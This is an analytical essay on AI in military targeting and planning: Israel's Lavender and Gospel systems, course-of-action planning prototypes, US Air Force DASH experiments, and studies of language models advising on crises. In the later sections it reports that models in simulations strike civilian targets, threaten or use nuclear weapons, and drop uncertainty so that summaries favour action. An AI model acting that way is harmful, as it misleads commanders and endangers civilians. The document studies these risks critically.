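Abraham reports that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases, and the army then approved sweeping use of its lists.

Because the sample came from people Lavender had already flagged, the 90 percent measures precision, the share of flagged people who were flagged correctly. It can't be the share of all 2.3 million residents classified correctly, because that would mean 230,000 errors. Even if all 37,000 flags had been wrong, Lavender would also have had to miss more than 190,000 militants. The figure also doesn't measure recall, the share of militants who were flagged, because the sample included nobody Lavender had passed over.

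If the figure held for the whole list at its peak, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. A sample of 300 would give a margin of error of about three percentage points, but the other uncertainties are probably larger. The check applied to the threshold then in use, and lowering the threshold normally reduces precision. It also tested for "affiliation with Hamas", a looser standard than membership of the military wing that could include some of the civil servants in the training data. People in Gaza kept changing phones and losing touch with their families, so a match that was correct in October could be wrong by November.

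After the approval, officers no longer had to look at the raw intelligence or ask why Lavender had marked someone. For suspected junior militants, the sources said, the only remaining check on identity was whether the target was a man, on the assumption that the armed groups had no women in their ranks. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, and said it does not take long to tell a male voice from a female one. A separate examination of expected civilian deaths followed. One person checking the whole list of 37,000 would need about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks, at 20 seconds per name, and about 18 years at an hour per name.

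The check on sex could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a male police officer or a man with the wrong nickname. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that a militant had given to a son, an older brother or another man, and a male voice would always have passed the check.

This is also a case of omission, although the name was on the screen. A rating reduces hundreds of facts about a person to one number. The data may have contained a sign that a phone had changed hands, but an officer who saw only the rating could not weigh it.

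One of Abraham's sources, an officer, defended the practice by arguing that war leaves no time to examine every junior suspect, so it is worth accepting the machine's margin of error and saving analysts for senior commanders. B. added that a statistical mechanism was more trustworthy than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. B.'s point has some force when both would be judging the same person, but the army had not previously tried to judge tens of thousands of junior suspects in this way. In earlier wars it reserved attacks on people in their homes for senior figures and built the case against each one by hand. Without Lavender, the army probably would not have struck the homes of most people on the list.

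Abraham's sources disagree on how long this lasted. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions. Others said the sweeping approval came about two weeks in, and one said the expansion to everyone Lavender had marked came a few weeks after that. The sources said the army had stopped mass-producing such targets by April 2024.

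### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement to the Guardian, which the AI Incident Database reproduces as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources on members of armed groups. The military says the database is not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack, and that no AI system is used to predict whether a person is a terrorist. According to the statement, analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful, and officers must assess the expected harm to civilians for each strike.

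*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes that Israel has played the system down as a glorified Excel sheet. Even if that is partly true, a spreadsheet that sorts people by rating and cuts off the list at some value is still a filter in the sense that matters here.

The Israeli military's denial that any system predicts who is a militant is harder to reconcile with its own earlier statements. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", the officer said, adding that people make the final decisions. Abraham obtained footage of the lecture and the slides. This material is good evidence that Israel had such a tool, which it first used in May 2021, but no evidence that officers later skipped their checks.

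So the dispute is mainly about what happens in practice, because officers can spend 20 seconds on each name even when a rule requires analysts to verify each target independently.

### What later evidence adds

Outside researchers have not been able to settle this. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, written about nine months into the war, concludes that nobody can fully test the reported claims without access to the systems, though its author thinks the evidence points to speed more than accuracy. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) make a similar point about such systems in general in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Wolf treats the factual basis as debated and uses Lavender only as an illustration, but cites a December 2024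 Washington Post report alongside Abraham's for both the ratings and the check on sex.

The September 2026 documentary *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage, added more testimony. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, describe interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. The 2024 investigation had a quarter as many interviewees. The film is only partly independent support, because Abraham worked on both and some of the film's testimony had already appeared in earlier articles.

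The IDF responded to the documentary *NAZA* by saying that targeting has seven stages and that the people in the film served only in the first, according to i24NEWS's *IDF: ‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026). A week later, the IDF said the testimony was anonymous and uncorroborated and came from junior staff, according to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026).

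If six further stages did check each person's identity, the final precision could have been much better than Lavender's. But the directors say that some of the officers they interviewed repeatedly gave the clearance to bomb, which doesn't sound like the first of seven stages. The military could resolve the disagreement by publishing what share of names the later stages rejected, since a high share would support its account.

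### Gospel

Gospel is a companion system that marks buildings and other structures. Rehak says much less is known about it, but it broadly sorts buildings by use, from private and commercial to military. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (December 2023) reported that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets. The military said it was using AI to select many of them in real time while reducing civilian casualties, but critics called the system unproven.

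In October 2026 the military denied letting AI select targets, Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. The two statements are compatible if "select" meant "propose" in the first and "approve" in the second. Proposing matters most for a filter because a building that Gospel never proposes may get no further attention, and somebody else has to catch one that it proposes wrongly.

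### When collection follows the ranking

Scores can also affect what the military learns next. Suppose the staff in the invented example uses all its drones and analysts to investigate the 1,890 people on the list. A month later it has confirmed 900 of them and cleared 990, but it has learned nothing about the 98,110 people it ignored. Its records contain no relevant people the system missed, so the system's recall appears to be 100 percent when it is actually 90.

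If engineers then retrain the model on the 900 confirmed cases, the scores of the 100 missing people are likely to drop further. These people probably scored low because they behave differently from the known cases, and the new training data contain many more examples of the familiar pattern but still none of theirs.

The same can happen with places. If drones fly over the highest-scoring districts, most reported activity will come from those districts, partly because the drones are there to record it. A district without flights produces no sightings, so its score stays low. Human rankings can have this effect too. Before the Iran war, officials put fixed facilities low on the list of targets to update, which made it less likely that anyone would re-examine the building in Minab.

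Lavender shows parts of this loop. According to B., Israel had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war, so the known cases the model learned from may have been mostly people whom intelligence already considered worth watching. After Lavender marked people, officers entered their names into tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", which sent an alert when a person entered the family home. One officer, acting without instructions, added about 1,200 names because the number of attacks had fallen. Surveillance therefore followed the ranking, but it checked whether people were at home and did little to test whether they were militants.

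Abraham does not report that anyone retrained Lavender on its own results, so the last step of the loop is only a possibility here. The outcomes of strikes could have exposed some errors, and Ben Kimon reports that the military denies ignoring them. But even a careful investigation of every strike would have covered only people the system had marked and those who died near them, so it would have produced no evidence about anyone Lavender had wrongly passed over.

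## How courses of action are generated and ruled out

Lavender and Gospel scored people and buildings that already existed, but a plan has to be thought of before it can be ranked. Planning software can rank a good plan too low for anyone to read, much as a targeting system can with a name. It can also fail to generate the plan at all, in which case a later search of the program's files would find no trace of it.

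Most planning programs work in roughly the same order. Someone states the mission as a goal and a set of limits. The program generates candidate plans, removes those that break the limits, simulates the rest and ranks them by score. Militaries publish little about the programs they use, so the best descriptions come from research prototypes.

### Building a plan step by step

*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail a prototype from Zhengzhou University in China that plans an air attack in a two-dimensional simulator. Bombers must destroy a command centre behind layers of air defences, while fighters escort them and suppress the defences.

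A commander describes the mission in ordinary language, and the program receives the position, condition, ammunition and weapons of every unit on both sides. A component called Pathfinder searches the possible routes to the target. It scores each route on how well it fits the commander's intent and avoids threats, and keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring routes. Another component, Analyst, runs a quick simulation of each remaining route to estimate the chance of success, the losses and the time required. Planner turns the routes into timed orders for every aircraft, such as to reach a point, launch a weapon or escort a bomber. Validator checks the orders against fixed rules on resources, timing and logic. If it finds a violation, Planner gets a description of the fault and tries again.

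The finished plans go through a fuller simulation. The attacking aircraft follow each plan rigidly while a simulated enemy reacts, and the program repeats the battle many times because hits and misses are partly random. It then combines three measures into one score, adding points for how often the attack destroys the target and subtracting points for lost aircraft and spent ammunition and for straying from the planned routes. The designers choose the weight of each measure.

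In simulated runs against a simple enemy, the method's plans succeeded 86 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for plans that a single language model wrote in one step, and they lost about 42 percent fewer aircraft. Removing Pathfinder reduced success to 65 percent, a bigger drop than for any other component, so discarding most of the routes early is useful, at least in this simulator.

Pathfinder rules out routes when a plan consists of little more than the route itself. It might reject a route past a missile battery as too dangerous, even though that route could be the best one available if fighters suppressed the battery first. Planner coordinates the fighters, but only for the routes that Pathfinder kept.

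Hard limits can hide options in a similar way. If the force has twelve missiles and a plan needs thirteen, the program rejects the plan, however good it is otherwise. A human staff can ask for another missile, but the program can flag that possibility only if its designers have made the limit flexible, for instance by having it report that a plan would work with one more.

### What the score counts

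The cost formula in this system counts only the attacker's own aircraft and ammunition, not civilians near the target or what the enemy might do the next day. That is reasonable for a prototype with no towns on its map. A military could add civilian deaths to the formula, but someone would then have to decide how many aircraft one death is worth, and a commander who saw only the final score would probably never learn what number they chose.

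The weights alone can determine which plan ranks first. Suppose plan A destroys the target in 90 percent of runs and has a penalty of 0.6, while plan B destroys it in 75 percent and has a penalty of 0.2. If the designers multiply the penalty by 0.2 before subtracting it from the success rate, A scores 0.78 and B scores 0.71. If they multiply it by 0.5, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.65. Both weights sound sensible, and nothing in the mission order determines which one to use.

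Choosing an objective that is easy to count has gone badly wrong before. In Vietnam, where holding ground meant little, American commanders measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Gallitelli recounts that units exaggerated the figures to please their superiors, and that the count didn't measure how determined the Viet Cong were. A later book reported that only 2 percent of American commanders considered it an effective measure. Software designed to maximise the body count would have pursued the same flawed objective more efficiently.

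The Zhengzhou system never compares an attack with waiting, because Pathfinder searches for routes to the target and staying put isn't one. A plan to stay put would score about zero, since it would destroy nothing, lose nothing (if the enemy stayed put too) and follow its route exactly. Any attack with a negative score would therefore score worse than waiting.

### The orders a program can give

A list of permitted orders also rules out courses of action in COA-GPT, a US Army prototype that drafts plans with a language model. The paper *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) includes the full instructions given to the model. Every friendly unit had to receive one of two commands: move to a point and attack any enemy on the way, or engage a particular enemy unit. The model had no command to wait, scout or withdraw.

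The instructions also included extracts from military doctrine that list area defence and withdrawal among the basic defensive tasks, but the model had almost no way to order a defence. It could in effect hold a unit in place by ordering it to attack its own position, but the mission was to cross a river and destroy all hostile forces, which gave the model little reason to look for this workaround.

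The scoring pushed in the same direction. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and each retreat across a bridge. Pulling a unit back across a bridge therefore lowered the score as much as losing it. With 16 friendly units and 17 enemy ones, a force that crossed the river, destroyed the enemy and lost all its own units would score 170 points, while a force that stayed on its own bank would score zero. A reader could have spotted this problem from the separate casualty count, but not from the score alone.

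Adding a "scout" command to COA-GPT or the Zhengzhou system wouldn't help much by itself, because both systems receive the location of every enemy unit at the start and their units carry out their original orders to the end. Reconnaissance can be useful in a simulation only if some information is hidden and the plan can change once the scouts report back.

Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT on a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. They generated five plans with each version of the program and ran each plan ten times. A person gave feedback in two fixed sentences, for instance telling both aviation units to attack the enemy's aircraft. The best version scored 3.4 percent below a human expert, who was limited to the same two kinds of command but could give new orders throughout the battle. COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods did, and the researchers suspect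 this is because each unit got only one order. Overall, the program planned quite well, but the test covered only one kind of attack, against an enemy that mostly stayed in fixed positions.

According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), soldiers used COA-GPT outside the game in July at Fort Irwin, California, during the Army's largest experimental exercise. Leaders can now draw their intentions on a shared map, and researchers can swap components. The Army still calls it a testbed and has published no new results comparing its plans with human ones.

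### The simulated enemy

A simulation can test a plan only against the enemy its designers built. Huang and colleagues ran the same seven plans against three versions of a simulated enemy. The first version made no predictions. The second predicted where the attackers would go using a language model with standard training, and the third used one trained to give more weight to bombers. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each plan destroyed the target.

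| Plan | No prediction | Standard training | Extra attention to bombers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 90 | 53.3 |
| 2 | 66 | 80 | 53.3 |
| 3 | 84 | 50 | 53.3 |
| 4 | 66 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 68 | 70 | 66.7 |
| 6 | 74 | 60 | 60 |
| 7 | 78 | 80 | 73.3 |

Plan 3 was the best of the seven against the first enemy and the worst against the second, while Plan 1 went from worst to best. Even if the researchers ran each plan only 50 times, luck would rarely produce swings that large. The smaller gaps in the last column are less reliable. The researchers report 100 runs for their simulations, but 100 runs can't produce a rate of 53.3 percent. Fifteen runs could, and with so few, a gap of 20 points could easily be chance.

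Huang and colleagues suggest that decoys misled the enemy that had standard training. If so, a staff using that simulator would have recommended Plan 1 because of a weakness in the software that a real enemy might not share, and they could not have seen this from the ranking. In another test, plans from one language model succeeded 67 percent of the time against an enemy controlled by a general-purpose language model, and 4 percent of the time against one controlled by the specialised model.

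*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a design for the South Korean military that would play every friendly plan against the single most likely enemy plan and recommend the one with the best chance of success. A plan that keeps a reserve in case the enemy does something less likely would get no credit for the reserve, which would look idle. The design has some good features, including an enemy map that uses solid lines for units someone has seen and dashed lines for units the software has only guessed at. But the simulation has to keep this distinction as well, or the program will plan against guesses as if they were sightings.

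Park and colleagues also write that current AI can generate "all possible" courses of action, given data on routes, the enemy and friendly forces. That can be literally true only for very small problems. In the COA-GPT scenario, even if each of the 16 friendly units could only be ordered to engage one of the 17 enemy units, there would be nearly 49 billion billion combinations. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 1,500 years. Park and colleagues may mean all the broad approaches, which is more plausible, but then someone has to decide what counts as a separate approach. They propose the design but report no experiment with it.

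### The Air Force experiments of 2025

The best-known comparisons with human planners come from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week experiments that the US Air Force runs in Las Vegas. Most official details come from Deb Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer, and no round has produced a published dataset that outsiders could check.

In the summer of 2025, DASH 2 covered only the task of choosing the best available weapon system to destroy a target that someone had already identified. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* explains that six companies and one military team watched crews do the job by hand, built tools for it, and then compared crews with and without the tools. The task began after the decision to destroy the target, so leaving it alone could hardly have been among the answers.

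Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the difference at 400-fold per plan. But Claude added that some of the software's plans weren't completely viable and that a person would have to check them. If checking takes a minute per plan, ten plans take a little over ten minutes, and the advantage shrinks to about five-fold.

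The mistakes were subtle. Claude's example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon when cloud would interfere with it. The tool lacked a constraint, so it let through a plan that wouldn't work, but an officer who knew the weapon could spot the error. Adding the constraint would fix this but could hide workable options. If engineers ruled out infrared weapons whenever the forecast was cloudy, the program would also exclude them on a day when the cloud broke, and no officer would see that option.

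Henley's account is more positive than Claude's. Henley describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" and mentions a case in which a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. Both accounts can be true if the human crews also made quite a few mistakes. The case also shows how much the recommendations can depend on one line of code that a team wrote in two weeks.

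DASH 3 followed that autumn, with military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain. This time they had to produce whole plans, including routes, refuelling and supporting aircraft. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool took under a minute and that 97 percent of its plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met the same standard.

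The problems were more varied than in DASH 2. Besides airstrikes, they included gathering intelligence on a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a drifting Navy ship. So planning software can handle tasks other than attack. But someone had assigned gathering intelligence as the mission, which is different from a program proposing it to a commander who had asked for a strike.

### What 97 against 48 means

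Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiments, listed many of the caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately stressed the participants and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was a fairly junior airman with no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and under pressure people forgot or misremembered parts of them.

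The winning company had also prepared the same material for its software, cleaning up every spreadsheet and converting the written guidance into a form the program could use. Some of the 49-point gap may come from that preparation rather than from better planning. A fairer test would have given some of the human planners a comparable aid, such as a one-page table of weapons and ranges.

The Air Force announced a validity rate only for the best tool, and compared it with typical human output. Picking the winner after the test makes it look better than it is. If six tools each produced valid plans 85 percent of the time, and judges looked at 30 plans from each, the best of the six would score about 93 percent on average through luck alone. Luck of this kind can't explain the 49-point gap between the winner and typical human output, but it is a reason to expect the tool to score below 97 percent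 next time. A comparison with the best human team would also have been useful.

The bigger limitation is that validity is judged pass or fail. A plan passes if it would work with the available forces and makes tactical sense, even if a much better one exists. A tool could score 100 percent by repeatedly proposing the same unimaginative but workable plan, while a team that produced one excellent plan and one unworkable one would score 50 percent. Commanders carry out only one plan, so they care most about how good the best option is and whether they can recognise it. If a human team wrote three plans, each with an independent 48 percent chance of being valid, at least one would be valid 86 percent of the time.

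DASH 3 is good evidence that a well-prepared program can quickly produce workable plans for problems with clean data, but weak evidence about which plans a commander should prefer. Weather entered the experiment only when human organisers announced its effects, such as the closure of an airfield. The human planners were tired and had too much to remember, but that makes them a realistic comparison for war, and they may be exactly the planners who need help. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

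### The 2026 rounds and Thunderforge

In May 2026, the Air Force ran a larger round called MASH, which linked tools from the earlier rounds into a chain. *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* (Henley, U.S. Air Force, 2026) describes how the chain works and gives the date in a photo caption. The first tool recommends actions to take against a target. The second ranks the weapons or other capabilities best suited to each action. The third takes each pairing in order of rank and adds the support needed to make it a full plan.

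If the first tool in this chain doesn't list jamming a radar as a possible action, the second won't look for a jammer and the third won't plan the aircraft to support it. The final list could still be long and well ordered. Ohlund wants the computers to consider every possible effect and present the "highest quality menu of decisions" to the right commander. Their ability to do so depends largely on how complete the first list is.

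One captain said the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single task a week earlier, and could finish five or six in that time with the tool. The team had also gained a week's practice by then, so the tool probably doesn't account for the whole speedup. The organisers reported that the number and quality of plans rose sharply in the second week, but gave no validity rate to compare with the 97 percent.

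*DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Henley, U.S. Air Force, 2026) reports that the rules of engagement changed while crews were working in the latest round, held in July. This is a harder and more realistic test, because a tool has to detect that a plan it approved ten minutes ago is now forbidden, and ideally that one it rejected is now allowed. A program that deletes rejected plans would have to generate them again. Ohlund said the experiments are moving toward ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. The share of valid plans will be an even weaker measure of performance on such problems. The Air Force has so far published no speed or validity figures for the July round.

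DASH mostly covers plans for the next few hours. Thunderforge, a separate Pentagon programme, is meant for the much larger plans of regional commands. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that Scale AI won the prototype contract in March 2025, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners, and that the Indo-Pacific and European commands would get the system first. Defense One (2025) lists Thunderforge's intended uses as developing campaigns, dividing resources across a theatre and strategic assessment. According to MeriTalk, AI agents are meant to simulate war games and refine proposed courses of action.

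There is little public evidence on how well algorithmic planning tools work. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for an eBook, advertises 36 percent faster planning. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a Breaking Defense item on the same eBook, reports only that planning teams finished mission analysis, the first part of planning, 36 percent faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. An unnamed "leading defense research organization" did the testing, but the study is unpublished, so the figure remains a vendor's claim.

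According to the same summary, AI agents can build a simulation scenario in hours, which used to take specialist programmers weeks. This may be the more important change, because a staff that can build scenarios quickly can test a plan against several different enemies. That would help with the problem shown by the Zhengzhou results. But if one company's agents write both the plans and the simulated enemy, both could have the same blind spot.

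### Three hundred answers to one problem

In DASH 2, two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Nobody can read at that rate, which allows about 0.6 seconds per solution. At one minute per solution, reading the solutions to a single problem would take about five hours.

If a system generates 300 options and an officer has time to read ten, the ranking removes the other 290, about 97 percent. When a human team writes three plans, the commander can read them all and disagree about which is best. Generating more options can therefore leave the commander with less control over the decision.

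Colonel Ohlund sees the abundance of plans as a safeguard. In DASH 3, Ohlund described "a rich solution space where many COAs are explored", so that options stay open as the situation develops. If a bridge collapses or a tanker aircraft breaks down, a staff with 300 plans on file is more likely than a staff with three to already have one that avoids the problem. But the extra plans help only if they differ in ways that matter.

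A long list of generated options may contain few real alternatives. Five types of aircraft, four weapons and fifteen launch times make 300 combinations, but all of them could be the same strike on the same building. Sorting by score makes this worse, because nearly identical plans get nearly identical scores and end up next to each other. If the best strike scores about 0.80 at any of its fifteen launch times and a quite different plan scores 0.78, the different plan ranks sixteenth at best, and an officer who reads only the top ten sees only versions of the same strike.

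The Air Force has published counts, speeds and validity rates for its experiments, but no measure of how much the options differed. COA-GPT's instructions, like Army doctrine, required each plan to differ significantly from the others. But the model itself had to explain why its plan met this requirement, and in the experiment it wrote one plan at a time. Human feedback also made the plans' scores vary less. Good advice should have that effect, but the smaller variation also suggests that the plans were becoming more alike.

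Huang and colleagues had a language model, human experts and their simulator each rank seven plans. The rankings differed, but all had the same three plans at the top, so a commander with time for only three would have seen the same ones whichever method the staff used. This is a little reassuring, but all seven plans were ways of bombing the same command center. Three plans written by hand, such as a strike tonight, a strike after another day of surveillance and a blockade, would have given the commander a wider choice than 300 launch times for one strike.

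## How language models tilt military advice

A commander with 300 plans on file needs them and the reports behind them condensed, and language models can now do that. *Stop Saying "AI"* notes that suppliers advertise these models for writing briefings, draft reports and explanations, and Maven's text tools already summarise documents. While a ranking program mostly affects whether the commander sees an item, a language model also affects how much space the item gets, whether doubts about it appear, and which recommendation comes first.

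### Two summaries of the same facts

The following example is an invented illustration. Twelve trucks left a depot at 2 a.m. The depot has held rockets before, but last month the same trucks carried flour. An intercepted call mentions a "delivery". Two of the four analysts on duty think the trucks are carrying rockets, and the other two don't know. A drone could inspect the trucks in 40 minutes, and they will reach a forest in 90. A language model could summarise this in either of two ways:

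> Summary A: Twelve trucks left a known rocket depot at 2 a.m., and an intercepted call refers to a delivery. Analysts assess that the trucks are carrying rockets. They will reach cover in 90 minutes. Recommend striking before then.

> Summary B: Twelve trucks that carried flour last month are on the road again. Only half the analysts on duty think the trucks are carrying rockets. A drone can inspect them in 40 minutes, well before they reach the forest. I recommend waiting for the drone.

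Neither summary contains a false statement. Summary A leaves out the flour, the drone and the two doubtful analysts, while B leaves out the depot's history and the call. "Analysts assess" is accurate, since two of them do, but most readers would think all four do. An officer who reads only A sees a deadline and no sign that there is time to look first.

Models do drop doubts in this way, although the best measurements come from outside the military. In *Possible or Definite?* (2026), three models summarized clinical notes for other clinicians. They kept only 50 to 55 percent of the uncertain findings and scored between 43 and 46 percent on preserving the stated degree of uncertainty. When they distorted the uncertainty, they almost always turned a hedged finding into a definite one. More careful instructions raised the preservation scores to between 56 and 63 percent, but much of the uncertainty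 was still lost.

Language models can distort a text without consistently tilting it in one direction. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that most of the older models it tested changed the framing of a text in about 15 percent of summaries, and one small model did so in 34.5 percent. But in news interviews, the tone moved from negative to neutral about as often as from neutral to negative, which looks more like noise. Dropping a hedge, however, nearly always makes a claim sound more certain. Intelligence reports often hedge claims about threats, so losing the hedges will probably favour action more often than restraint.

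The problem may also be worse in a crisis. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews studies in which models reported about 94 percent confidence on average, regardless of how good their explanations were. The models were less likely to explain probabilities in more severe scenarios. If that holds for military reports, they would tend to leave out uncertainty when the commander most needs to know about it.

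### Models in charge of imaginary countries

Researchers have studied whether models favour some actions over others, mostly by putting them in charge of imaginary countries. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, describe the 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues that started much of this work. In each simulation, one model ran eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that a 2025 study found similar escalation in 12 later models.

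*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapts Rivera's design to the law of targeting. Six unnamed countries, all run by the same model, fight an air conflict over 14 turns. Each turn, a country takes up to three actions from a list of 30. The list includes five strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on dual-use sites such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Drinkall ran each of three models ten times in each of three regions, the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

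The benchmark counts strikes on civilian and dual-use targets. It also gives each kind of strike an expected number of civilian casualties, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital, averaged from three real attacks. It uses these figures to calculate the average harm per strike and the worst strike in each simulation.

| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with any civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Expected casualties per strike, turns 1–4 | Expected casualties per strike, turns 10–14 |
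|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 3.47 | about two-thirds | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one-third | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | about one-sixth | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

LLaMA and Gemini are the only two models with a statistically clear gap in the number of civilian strikes. The models barely differed on dual-use targets. The last two columns are averages per strike across civilian and dual-use targets. The increase therefore means that all three models moved towards deadlier kinds of target as the conflict went on, which a single-question test would miss.

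Half the available actions are strikes, which Drinkall concedes may have encouraged aggression. But if every country used all its actions, a program choosing at random would strike civilian targets about 42 times per simulation, compared with 3.47 times for the worst model. The models therefore avoided civilian targets most of the time. This is somewhat reassuring, but a staff that follows the law should never propose bombing a refugee camp.

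Region had no detectable effect on civilian strikes. Compared with the South China Sea, Gemini hit dual-use targets 1.82 times as often in the Middle East, and both Gemini and LLaMA hit them about 1.5 times as often in Eastern Europe. Most other regional comparisons showed no clear difference. With only ten runs per region for each model, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate bias.

### Nuclear crises

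In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because of a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a chosen action with a more extreme one.

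In the games, no model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when it was losing. A model with the same tendency that advised a commander would leave concessions off the list of options.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most with circumstances. Without a deadline, it crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its games and lost every game against the other models, partly because it kept predicting that they would show more restraint than they did. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in every game and won three-quarters of them. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, the results show that models don't always tilt advice towards force. A headquarters that relied on GPT-5.2's forecasts in the games without deadlines would have had too little warning of an attack.

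*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to staff work because the models it tests recommend a course of action to a government. Specialists in international relations wrote its 151 scenarios. Eight models answered each version of each scenario five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers. In crises that could escalate, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat, and no model recommended nuclear use in 2 percent or more of its answers.

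Payne's 95 percent is much higher partly because it counts games that included nuclear use, not individual decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, almost half the games would include it. Payne's scenarios probably account for much of the remaining gap, since some included a warning that an opportunity might not come again, and the models played leaders with scripted personalities, one of them tolerant of risk.

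The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. On average, they recommended nuclear options in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call such differences bias, because some may follow real doctrine. A staff should still know about them if it uses a model to play the enemy in a war game.

A model's caution in one area is a poor guide to its caution in another. Claude never recommended nuclear use, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models did. The arms control result also depends on the options offered. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models picked it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control. In all 14, they proposed cooperating under certain conditions, which the original choice between cooperating and not cooperating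 did not allow.

### How the question changes the answer

Repeating or rewording a question can change a language model's military advice. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models to advise a president in their own words. In one answer, GPT-4 advised withdrawing a destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops for now. In another answer to the same prompt, it advised spending $200 million on automated ship defences and letting sailors use flares and sound cannon. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning also altered the advice, even with random sampling turned off, but by less than repeating the same prompt did at the normal sampling setting.

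Newer models still give inconsistent advice. In the nuclear benchmark, all five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

The language used can also affect a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country on whether to strike an opponent that could not retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. The rate rose to 93 percent when the English prompt also told the model to reason in English, and was 37 percent when it told the model to reason in Japanese. Allies who use the same model in different languages could therefore get different advice about the same facts.

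Five of the nine models recommended launching a nuclear strike in most runs, whatever the language. But Touchent told the models in the prompt that their leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians. The prompt also presented the task as a game, because several models refuse to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. The experiment is good evidence of how these models respond when a prompt makes winning the only goal, but not of how often they would propose a nuclear strike in ordinary planning.

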